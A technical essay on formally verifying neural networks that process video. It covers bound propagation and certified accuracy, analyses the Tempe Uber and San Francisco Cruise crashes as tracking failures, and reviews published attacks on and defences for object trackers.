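# Formal verification of neural networks over video: from single images to streams of frames

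## From a single image to a stream of frames: the background

Formally verifying a neural network means proving by computation that its output meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Testing gives weaker evidence because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a network that classifies handwritten digits. They ran a standard automated search, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, for a change to an image of an eight that would make the network misclassify it. The network still classified the worst image from that search as an eight. An exhaustive search then found another image, within the same limit on how much each pixel could change, that the network classified as a two.

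Most research on verifying vision networks concerns single images. A camera on a car or an aircraft delivers a stream, which is a sequence of frames in time order with no fixed end. Software usually combines several of these frames before the vehicle brakes or steers. Verification over video is the attempt to prove properties of this whole system, and most of its vocabulary and methods come from the work on single images.

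### What a proof about one image establishes

Take a classifier that computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Let x be an image that it correctly assigns to class k, and write fⱼ(x) for the score of class j. The perturbation set is the set of altered inputs for which the guarantee must hold. The usual choice is every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most a small number ε (epsilon). Local robustness is the property that the output stays correct throughout that set:

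fₖ(z) > fⱼ(z) for every class j ≠ k and every image z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i.

The property is local, so a proof of this formula covers only the neighbourhood of one image, not the next photograph or a change outside the set, such as a heavy blur. The proof also depends on somebody knowing the right label for x.

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, returns one of three verdicts: proved, counterexample (an actual image in the set that breaks the property) or unknown. A certificate is a proved guarantee for a given input and perturbation set. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves the property whenever it holds. The field's annual competition weights soundness heavily. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a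 tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Bugs in the code can make even a tool based on a sound method return wrong results. The organisers recorded wrong results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, from a single case for the winner to 955 for an early-stage entry with a fault in its counterexample output.

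That winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. This figure somewhat overstates what the tools can do, because people who propose problems tend to pick networks the tools can handle. Certified accuracy is a more cautious measure. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.54% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% at ε = 2/255, or two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. At 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, and 35.49% were certified. At the smaller ε, the verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of images, which explains part of the gap between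 the two percentages. Most of the rest comes from real counterexamples.

If a certification rate of 66% also held for video at 30 frames a second, about ten frames each second would have no certificate. These frames would probably come in runs, since neighbouring frames look alike.

### How a verifier bounds a network

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value the network can produce on the perturbation set. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Consider a neuron with two pixel inputs, 0.5 and 0.4, and let ε be 0.1, so that the pixels range over [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5]. The neuron multiplies the first pixel by 2 and the second by −1, adds the results and subtracts 0.5. The rule that Gowal and colleagues use finds the centre of the output range and then its radius:

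centre = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1

radius = |2| × 0.1 + |−1| × 0.1 = 0.3

So the value lies in [−0.2, 0.4]. Many networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves [0, 0.4]. That range is the input to the next layer, and the process repeats until it reaches the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, local robustness holds. The whole calculation takes about as much computing as running the network twice.

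The ranges always contain the true values, but they are often much too wide. Suppose the same layer has a second neuron with identical weights, and the next layer subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. The true difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic does not account for both values coming from the same pixels, so it yields [−0.4, 0.4]. This extra width builds up through a deep network until the verifier returns "unknown" for an image that is robust.

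Other methods keep more of the relations that intervals lose, but take more computing time. Linear bound propagation, which *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes, replaces plain ranges with two linear functions and carries them back from the outputs to the inputs. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) encloses all possible outputs in star sets, shapes that preserve linear relations between pixels. A verifier can also split a hard problem into smaller cases and bound each separately. The best tools in the 2026 competition combined splitting with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

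A Lipschitz constant gives a quicker and cruder certificate. It is a number L that limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Here the function is the lead that the correct class has over its nearest rival. If the lead is 3 and L is 20, a single division shows that no input change smaller than 3/20 = 0.15 can close the gap. But L has to hold even at the most sensitive point in the input space. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, note that such methods scale well but often give conservative bounds for this reason.

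Recent work on single images has also moved beyond class labels. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify a network that locates 23 landmark points on a parked aircraft, which other software uses to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. In one set of experiments, they made altered copies of each image by pasting in objects such as people and vehicles. The perturbation set contained every blend of the original with one to four of these copies. Earlier methods checked each landmark against its own tolerance, whereas Luo and Liu check all 23 errors together against what the position calculation can tolerate. With one altered copy, and the pasted object clear of the aircraft, they certified 99.5% of images at the loosest tolerance, against 47.5% for separate checks. At half that tolerance, the figures were 99.0% and zero. At a tenth of it,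 their own rate fell to 10.3%, although random sampling found no failure in 88.7% of the images. They attribute the gap to loose bounds, so failure to certify there means "unknown". Checking outputs jointly matters for video because a requirement on a stream can involve outputs from different frames.

### Three kinds of system that process video

A detector is a network that outputs labelled boxes around the objects in one frame. A tracker links those boxes across frames into tracks, each a running record of one object's position, speed and identity. For every new frame, the tracker predicts where each object should be, usually with a Kalman filter, and matches these predictions to the detector's boxes. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector followed by a tracker as the dominant approach to tracking several objects, and one that autonomous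 driving systems widely use.

Three numbers determine much of what happens next. The overlap score, or IoU (intersection over union), is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two 10 × 10 boxes offset sideways by 2 share 80 square units and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. The confirmation count, H, is the number of frames in which an object must be detected before the tracker reports it. The retention limit, R, is the number of frames the tracker keeps a track without a matching detection.

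These rules are old and fairly stable. The tracker in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016) already had a minimum overlap for a match, a probation period for new tracks and early deletion of lost ones. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes the same loop, with an adjustable overlap threshold and maximum lost time. For a camera at 30 frames a second, Jia and colleagues set H to 6 frames (0.2 seconds) and R to 60 frames (2 seconds). A higher H filters out more false detections but delays the report of real objects. A higher R bridges longer gaps but keeps dead tracks for longer.

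**3D convolutional networks.** An ordinary convolutional network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the height and width of an image. A 3D CNN also slides them across time. Its input is a fixed-length clip cut from the stream, which Varghese and colleagues write as an array of channels × frames × height × width. In video classification, the output is one label for the whole clip, such as the action it shows. Because the network keeps no information from one clip to the next, it resembles an image classifier with a very large image, which has so far made it the easiest of the three to verify with existing tools. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) handle 3D CNNs by adding a time dimension to the sets they already used for images.

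A **recurrent network** processes one frame at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates with each new frame. In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019), a CNN extracts features from individual frames and a recurrent network captures the dynamics between adjacent ones. The hidden state can in principle retain information from any earlier frame. An engineer can work out how long a tracker's mistake may last from its settings H and R, but a recurrent network has no such settings because training determines what the hidden state retains and for how long.

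### What changes with a stream

The most obvious change is the size of the input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while one second of video at the same resolution and 30 frames a second has 92,160. The extra inputs also loosen the bounds. In the interval calculation above, each input adds to the radius, so the radius for a filter that spans three frames includes contributions from all three.

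Changes in neighbouring frames are also related. A sticker on a road sign appears in every frame that shows the sign, and a smudge on the lens stays in the same place. The standard perturbation set instead lets every pixel in every frame change independently. Varghese and colleagues argue that this misrepresents real threats to video and makes proofs needlessly hard. For example, a filter might subtract a pixel in one frame from the same pixel in the next. If both pixels shift by the same amount, the difference stays the same, but interval bounds let it move by up to 2ε in either direction. A verifier that can represent the relation between frames can prove more, but the proof then covers only disturbances that are shared in the assumed way.

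A temporal specification is a precise requirement on a sequence of outputs, for example that a detected object does not vanish for more than a set number of frames. No single frame can satisfy or violate it. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Fulton, Hunt and colleagues named object permanence among the properties that matter most for autonomous systems. They observed that verification methods for CNNs scaled to large inputs but "do not consider the temporal nature of classification tasks". That was fair at the time but is now partly out of date, since tools such as NNV3 verify video classifiers. Even so, Varghese and colleagues wrote in 2026 that few works address video classifiers. The object-detection benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 competition uses one 52 × 52 image at a time. An image passes if, under every allowed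 change, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. The benchmark does not test how the boxes line up from one frame to the next.

Finally, earlier outputs can affect later ones through a tracker's tracks or a recurrent network's hidden state. They can also do so through the outside world, when the network's output steers a vehicle and so moves the camera, which engineers call a closed loop. A certificate for frame 100 may then have to allow for everything the system could have done with the previous 99 frames. Since a stream has no fixed end, the possibilities have no natural limit.

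### Masking, exposing and enlargement

A per-frame failure is a wrong network output on one frame, judged on that frame alone. Its consequences depend on the stages that follow.

Masking occurs when a later stage uses other frames to keep a failure from reaching the final output. For instance, if a detector misses a car in one frame, the tracker can keep the car's track until the detector finds it again. At the settings above, the tracker would drop the car only after the detector missed it in 60 consecutive frames. A verifier that reports every missed detection as a violation therefore overstates the system's failures, even though its reports about the detector are correct.

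Exposing means comparing frames to find a failure that no single frame shows. Suppose a detector outputs a box for a car in every frame except frame 11. The output for frame 11 alone could come from an empty road, but comparing it with the outputs for the other frames reveals the failure. Unlike local robustness, this comparison needs no human labels. It cannot reveal an object that the detector misses in every frame, because the error is the same throughout.

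A tracker can also prolong the effects of a detector's error. Jia and colleagues altered the detector's input so that the box around a car disappeared and a similar box appeared slightly to one side. The tracker matched the false box to the existing track and updated the car's estimated velocity accordingly. Some attacks succeeded with only one altered frame. The detector's output was correct again from the next frame on, but the false track could persist for up to R frames, and the tracker did not output the real car until it had been detected H times.

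## The 2018 Tempe crash: changing labels and lost tracking history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV with an operator in the driver's seat, was running a self-driving system that Uber was developing. Its sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept detecting her until the car hit her. A rule for combining detections over time made individual errors worse, as in the tracker attack by Jia and colleagues, although in Tempe nobody had tampered with the input.

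The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's perception from its logs. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains the final timeline. The perception system combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to the investigation's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system's priority scheme favoured some tracking methods over others and took account of how recent each observation was.

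Radar supplied the first label in the timeline and lidar supplied the rest. In the forward camera's recording, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. The crash therefore concerns perception over time more broadly than video. But the rule that dropped her history used labels and positions, so it could also discard the tracking history of objects detected by a camera.

### The last 5.6 seconds

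The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. Times below are in seconds before impact.

| Time | Label | Predicted path | Earlier positions used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No, first detection |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | No, treated as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No, label changed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV | Yes |
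| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Standing still after each change, otherwise along the left lane | Only while the label stayed the same |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No, label changed |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Yes |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane | No, label changed |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | No, label changed |

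At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer to the right of the object. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The system never labelled her a pedestrian and never predicted that she would cross the road. It detected the emergency only when she was already in the SUV's path.

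### What a new label did to the old positions

The system predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history. The label supplied a goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the system had detected the object. When the label changed, the system stopped using this history and treated the object as new. An object labelled "other" also had no goal, so the system predicted that it would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path.

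A system needs at least two positions to measure someone's speed, and two positions a second apart are enough to show that the person is walking sideways. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, Herzberg would have moved about 2.5 metres towards the SUV's lane between the first detection and the 3.8-second mark. The system detected her during that time but did not combine those positions. A tracker's retention limit would not have helped, because the system kept detecting her.

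This rule can greatly increase the effect of a labelling error. A system that updates ten times a second and gets one label in ten wrong would make about one error a second. Each isolated error changes the label twice, first to the wrong label and then back. The system would therefore lose its history about twice a second, even though 90% of its labels were right.

However, keeping the history might not have been enough in Tempe. The bicycle label lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and the system used earlier positions for most of that time. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane, presumably because the goal outweighed about a second of sideways movement. The NTSB cautions that path prediction relied on many factors beyond those in the timeline, so the relative weight of goal and history is uncertain.

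### The other causes

The board attributed the wrong path predictions to a combination of three problems. The system did not identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, it dropped her history whenever the label changed, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The first two problems made the third worse, because without that goal the system could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed speed. This sometimes worked, but only if the system kept detecting the person and labelling them a pedestrian. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests, so this weakness was foreseeable.

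Uber's limits on automatic braking were a separate problem. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), and the rate at which braking could build up was also limited. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the system suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision after that second, the system would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

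Based on the logged speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Tempe police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, not counting the time brakes take to respond. Immediate hard braking would therefore have at least made the impact much slower, even though the prediction came so late. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

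The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, rather than any of these software problems. It attributed that failure to her looking at her phone, where she was streaming a television show. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to counter their complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The lost tracking history therefore helps explain why the software failed, but it explains less of Herzberg's death.

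### From single frames to requirements on the stream

A test of single frames could check whether the system detected an object where Herzberg was and whether it labeled that object correctly. The system would have passed the detection check at every step in the timeline, but it would have failed the label check throughout if only "pedestrian" counted as correct. If the test also accepted "bicycle" for a person pushing one, the steps at 2.6, 2.5 and 1.2 seconds would pass the label check.

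Single-frame testing could have found a problem here, but it would have been misleading about when things got worse. At 2.6 seconds, the lenient test would have recorded an improvement, from "vehicle" or "other" to "bicycle", just as the system dropped the history again and predicted that Herzberg would stand still. A proof of local robustness for the bicycle label would have the same limitation, since it would not establish whether the system still uses the positions from before the label appeared.

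Requirements on the stream can address the path directly. The recorded sequence breaks both of these:

- If an object has kept moving for the past second, the system must not predict that it will stand still.
- If an object that the system has detected for at least three seconds enters the car's lane, the system must have predicted this at least two seconds before the car reaches it.

The system broke the rule about moving objects at 4.2, 2.6 and 1.5 seconds before impact, and during the switching in between. It also broke the rule about advance warning because it did not place Herzberg even partly in the SUV's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact. The two-second minimum comes from Uber's own braking limits. A full stop from 44 mph within those limits takes about 41 metres, and the SUV was that far away slightly more than two seconds before impact.

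Neither requirement mentions labels, so a program could check both automatically. Temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about time, can express them precisely enough for this. The program would have to link detections by position. If it relied on the driving system's own record of which object was which, every change of label would appear to introduce a new object with no past, and the program would miss the violation. The rule about moving objects would also need exceptions, because it is often reasonable to predict that a person walking towards a kerb will stop there.

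### Uber's rerun with changed software

After the crash, Uber changed the system so that an object keeps its history when its label changes. It also added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians and removed the one-second suppression of braking. When investigators asked what difference these changes would have made, Uber ran a simulation using the sensor data from the crash and a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version correctly labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. The new version also predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

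This is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to avoid the crash. It is much weaker evidence about the history rule, because the new version included all of these changes and others. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian early on, and if that label held, the system hardly needed the new protection against changing labels. A more informative experiment would have changed only the history rule in the old software.

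The result also covers just one sequence and gives little indication of how often the new software would brake unnecessarily. Uber told investigators that false emergencies had not led to more hard braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

### A lost track in San Francisco

A pedestrian's track also failed in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, but for a different reason. A hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data for Cruise, which published a redacted version of Exponent's report (Cruise, 2024).

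The car detected the woman 38.3 seconds before hitting her and tracked her correctly until the Nissan struck her. Within a second of that collision, the car's labelling and tracking of her became intermittent. It began sending commands to brake and steer only 0.25 seconds before hitting her, in response to an unidentified obstruction in the lane. Just before contact, only her raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on. The software's track put her at the side of the car, although she was in front of it. The car therefore registered a side impact and began to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error also contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane but the map had the edge of that lane wrong.

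Exponent concluded that the inaccurate position contributed to the car's movement after the collision, but the intermittent labels did not, because at that point the software treated any object other than a vehicle like a pedestrian. In Tempe, the system had detected Herzberg's earlier positions but stopped using them when her label changed. Requiring labels to stay the same would have caught the flickering labels in Tempe, but it would not have addressed the position error in San Francisco.

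Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, compares the car's behaviour to "forgetting" a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away. He argues that the car had recent information that somebody had probably been struck and then lost to tracking, so it should at least have waited for a remote operator's approval before moving again. Under this proposal, permission to move would depend on what the car had tracked before the collision, even if its sensors no longer detected anyone. Koopman also warns readers to assume that the published reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to the NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company said the defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still.

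## Attacks on object trackers: when one bad frame matters and when sixty do not

The tracks in Tempe and San Francisco broke down without any tampering. Security researchers break tracks on purpose, and their experiments show more precisely which errors a tracker tolerates and which it makes worse.

### One frame through a tracker

For each object, the tracker stores an estimate of the box's position and size and of how fast they are changing. With every new frame it goes through four steps:

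1. It moves each stored box forward by its estimated speed. A box at pixel 300 with a speed of 5 pixels a frame gets a predicted position of 305.
2. It computes the overlap score between every predicted box and every detected box, and chooses the set of pairs with the best total. It rejects any pair whose overlap is below a minimum.
3. For each accepted pair, a Kalman filter corrects the stored estimate. The filter takes the gap between the detected and the predicted position, then adds one fraction of it to the position and another to the speed. These fractions are the filter's gains.
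4. A detected box without a partner starts a candidate track, which the tracker reports after H detections. A track without a partner continues on prediction alone until the tracker deletes it after R frames.

Jia and colleagues usually set H = 6 and R = 60, and they also varied the amount of noise that the filter assumes in the detector's boxes. A low setting gives large gains, so the track follows each new box closely, while a high setting makes it mostly follow its own prediction.

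*Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* lists the filter's assumptions: motion and measurement are linear, errors are random with an average of zero and a known spread, and the next state depends only on the current one. Real trackers don't fully meet these assumptions but still work well where objects move fairly steadily. An attacker's box violates the assumption about errors, because the attacker chooses the error's direction and size. The assumption that only the current state matters helps explain why the damage lasts. The filter keeps no earlier frames, so once a false box has changed the stored speed, the filter has no record of the earlier speed.

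### Why sixty missed frames are hard to cause

To erase a car from the tracker's output, an attacker has to make the detector miss it in about 60 consecutive frames, because a single matching detection restarts the count. Jia and colleagues conclude from the ratio 59/60 that an attacker would need a per-frame success rate above 98%.

That figure understates the difficulty if frames are independent. An attack that succeeds on 98% of frames has about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of succeeding on 60 in a row, and an even chance requires a 98.9% success rate per frame. Jia and colleagues cite an attack that had a 72% success rate against a detector in a car driving at 30 km/h. At that rate, the chance of 60 successes in a row is about three in a billion.

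Real frames are not independent, since a sticker that fools the detector from one distance will probably still fool it a thirtieth of a second later. Long gaps in detection are therefore more likely than in the calculation, which assumes independence. In the extreme case, where the attack works in every frame or in none, a 98% success rate per frame would also be a 98% chance of success for the whole two seconds.

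Masking can also fail well before the retention limit. While the detector misses the car, the tracker keeps moving the box at the old speed. If the camera turns in the meantime, the predicted box may no longer overlap the car when detection resumes. Jia and colleagues found that attacks on detection alone succeeded this way in up to about 25% of cases.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, studied trackers that keep a lost track for about 30 frames. Attacks that hid a pedestrian for as many as 20 frames struggled to reach a 90% success rate, which the researchers present as a weakness of such attacks. But a rate anywhere near 90% would mean that many tracks broke about ten frames before the tracker would have discarded them. A tracker can keep a lost track for much longer than the track stays accurate enough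 to use.

### How one shifted box can do more damage

The tracker hijacking attack by Jia and colleagues works through the update step. The false box must be close enough to the predicted position for the tracker to accept it, but far enough away to distort the estimated speed.

A simplified filter with fixed gains illustrates this (the numbers are not from the experiment). Take a car whose box is 40 pixels wide and stays still in the image, so that the tracker predicts position 0 and speed 0. Let the minimum overlap score be 1/3, which for boxes of this size allows a sideways offset of up to 20 pixels. The position gain is 0.5 and the speed gain is 0.2. In one frame, the detector outputs the box 20 pixels too far to the right:

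new position = 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 pixels

new speed = 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 pixels a frame

If no later box matches the track, the track reaches 10 + 60 × 4 = 250 pixels after 60 more frames, more than six times the width of the car. A missed detection in the same frame would have left the track's position and speed at zero.

The outcome depends on whether the true box still matches the tracker's prediction. In the next frame the predicted position is 14 pixels from the true box, within the limit of 20, so the tracker accepts the box and the filter's update step starts to correct the error. After three correct frames the error is below 2 pixels.

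But suppose the detector also misses the car in the two frames after the shift. The predicted position moves from 14 to 18 and then to 22 pixels. When the true box returns, it is too far from the predicted position to match, so the tracker treats it as a new object and the old track keeps moving to the right. If the detector had simply missed the car in all three frames, the track would have stayed intact.

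Jia and colleagues found similar numbers in an experiment on 20 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving videos. In ten clips they tried to pull a parked car's track into the road, and in the other ten they tried to push the track of a car ahead out of the lane. They counted an attack as successful if the car's true box matched no existing track after the attack stopped. Success took two to three consecutive frames on average, both with the usual settings and with R = 5 and H = 2. Nearly 100% of the attacks succeeded with three frames.

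Attacking a single frame was enough in ten of 20 clips (50%) at one noise setting and in six (30%) at another. The higher rate came with the setting that gives each detection less weight, so reducing that weight is not an obvious remedy, although a difference of four clips is weak evidence either way.

These results are strong evidence of a weakness in the update rule, but they give little idea of how likely such an attack is on a road. Jia and colleagues chose the clips by hand from a random sample of 100 and altered the frames digitally. Lin and colleagues found that against ByteTrack, a newer tracker, hijacking was much less successful than their own attack, especially in crowds. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, add that the demonstration involved only one tracked object. They also cite later work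 that questioned whether a physical patch could reliably remove one box and create another at the same time.

A vehicle travelling at 25 metres a second covers 5 metres in the 0.2 seconds that the real car is missing, and 50 metres in the two seconds that the false track can last. The false track therefore looks like the greater danger, because a false car in the lane for that long could trigger an emergency stop. Reducing R to 5 would limit the false track to a sixth of a second, but the tracker would then delete a real car after five missed frames.

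### Swapped identities

Some errors have no such time limit. Lin and colleagues altered frames in which two pedestrians' paths crossed, to make the tracker swap their tracks. The attack succeeded in over 95% of cases and altered four frames on average. After the swap, each track matches a real person in every frame, so the tracker never starts counting towards deletion, and the wrong identities can last until the end of the video.

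Wang and colleagues caused identity errors without altering any image. Their attacker is a pedestrian or driver who abruptly changes speed near another person or vehicle. The tracker picks the set of matches with the best total score, so a bad prediction for one of them can change the match for both.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the tracker pairs predicted boxes with detected boxes to minimize the total distance between them, measured in pixels along a line. A man hurries up behind a woman and stops short. His box is detected at 180, but the filter predicted 220 from his earlier speed. Her box is detected at 205, and the filter predicted 195. The correct pairing gives a total distance of 40 + 10 = 50, while the swapped pairing gives 15 + 15 = 30, so the tracker swaps their identities.

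Wang and colleagues tested six trackers in a driving simulator and outdoors. In the simulator, a program calculated the attacker's path step by step against SORT, a simple and widely used tracker, and they used the same paths to test the other five. Outdoors, people used their own judgement to carry out the manoeuvres. The table gives the results for pedestrians crossing in front of a car. The figures in brackets are the rates of wrong identities among people who crossed paths without an attack.

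| Tracker | Simulator, same appearance | Outdoors, similar clothes | Outdoors, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% (15%) | 37.5% (16%) | 37.5% (16%) |
| ByteTrack | 45% (16%) | 37.5% (16%) | 32.5% (16%) |
| OC-SORT | 69% (15%) | 35% (10%) | 40% (12%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 74% (15%) | 30% (12%) | 32.5% (8%) |
| BoT-SORT | 78% (12%) | 37.5% (10%) | 17.5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | 77% (6%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

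Across all the scenarios, the attack succeeded in 45% to 93% of simulated trials on the five trackers other than SORT, and in 0% to 45% of outdoor trials. The outdoor figures use a looser definition of success that counts a transfer in either direction, whereas the simulator figures require a complete exchange that lasts.

The error rates without an attack may matter more for road safety. Outdoors, SORT gave the wrong identity in about one in six of these crossings. A path predictor that relies on these tracks would then combine one person's past with another's present position. The software in Tempe made a different error, discarding a pedestrian's history.

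Comparing appearance as well as position helps in some cases. BoT-SORT does this, and the success rate of outdoor attacks on it fell from 37.5% to 17.5% when the two people wore different clothes. Deep OC-SORT also compares appearance but did not improve in this scenario. StrongSORT resisted nearly all the human attempts, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to a filter that adapts its noise setting. However, it was the slowest of the six trackers and failed in most of the simulated attacks. Wang and colleagues also suggest adding depth measurements, which could separate people whose boxes overlap in the image. Tuning the filter for abrupt movements would probably cause more errors in ordinary traffic.

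In the simulator, the tracker received accurate boxes for everyone in every frame, so even a perfect certificate for the detector would not have ruled out the swap.

### Checking whether the motion fits the label

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a defence against attacks that change an object's label. For example, an attacker might mount a screen on the back of a car so that the detector in the car behind labels the first car a person. PercepGuard passes the track's sequence of boxes, without the image, to a small recurrent network that infers the type of object from its shape and motion. If the result differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. This exposes attacks in practice because one frame might plausibly show a person when the whole sequence does not.

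On real driving video, PercepGuard raised a false alarm for 5% of objects and caught over 99% of attacks by people who did not know about it. Against attackers who also tried to make the boxes move like a person's, detection fell to about 86% with the largest patches. When Man and colleagues added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, detection rose to 99%. These two rates are not directly comparable, because the test with speeds used simulated video and the one without used real video. In trials with physical screens and projectors, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks.

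The detector needs about five frames to reach a decision, which Man and colleagues translate into 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. However, their videos ran at five frames a second, so five frames covered a full second of movement. Objects move much less in a sixth of a second, so equal accuracy at 30 frames a second is doubtful without a separate test. False alarms also limit how the car can safely respond. At a false alarm rate of 5% per object, a street with 20 objects would produce one false alarm on average, so braking hard at every alarm would itself be dangerous.

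PercepGuard does not address hijacking. A hijacked track that slides into the next lane still moves like a car, so its motion fits its label. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) notes that PercepGuard is also limited by measuring motion with the same camera that the attacker is fooling.

Reifschneider studies how to defend ports against disguised attack boats, and proposes comparing the camera's label with motion measured by radar, so that a boat disguised as a pleasure craft would also have to move like one. In simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast the boat approached flagged 94–95% of boats. Adding a separate speed check gave false alarms for 4.9% of harmless vessels overall, but 12.3% of recreational ones. The tracks came from ships' radio transponders rather than radar. On a car, an independent radar track might also contradict a hijacked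 position, though Reifschneider did not test this.

A later defence seems to make attacks harder. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers who adapt to the defence need perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

### Smoothing and the delay it adds

Another approach is to check continually whether a track is still on its object and to search for the object again if it is not. *STORM* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a tracker that follows an object's position and orientation. A network compares the current image of the object with up to 16 images from earlier successful frames and outputs a mismatch score. If the score is high, the system resets the track by locating the object again.

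Blur or a passing hand can raise the score for a moment even though the track is correct. STORM therefore smooths it:

smoothed score = 0.9 × previous smoothed score + 0.1 × new score

The system resets only if the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. Deng and colleagues tested this rule on simulated sequences in which the track was correct, adding noise to the score for two or three frames. A rule that reacted to any single frame caused a false reset in 80–89% of the sequences. With smoothing and the three-frame condition, the rate was 2–3%.

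The result shows that the rule ignores short disturbances, as expected from its design. The test does not separate the effect of smoothing from that of the three-frame condition, and it involves no attacks. In another test, Deng and colleagues measured the benefit of resets in general by dropping frames from real videos and covering parts of the objects. Average recall, a measure of correct position and orientation, was 68% with STORM and 50% for a tracker without resets.

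Smoothing also delays the response to a real loss. Deng and colleagues do not report the delay, but we can calculate it from their settings. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score after n frames is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With a threshold of 0.5, the smoothed score first exceeds the threshold at frame 7 (0.52) and meets the three-frame condition at frame 9, or after 0.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. With a threshold of 0.8, the reset comes at frame 18, after 0.6 seconds.

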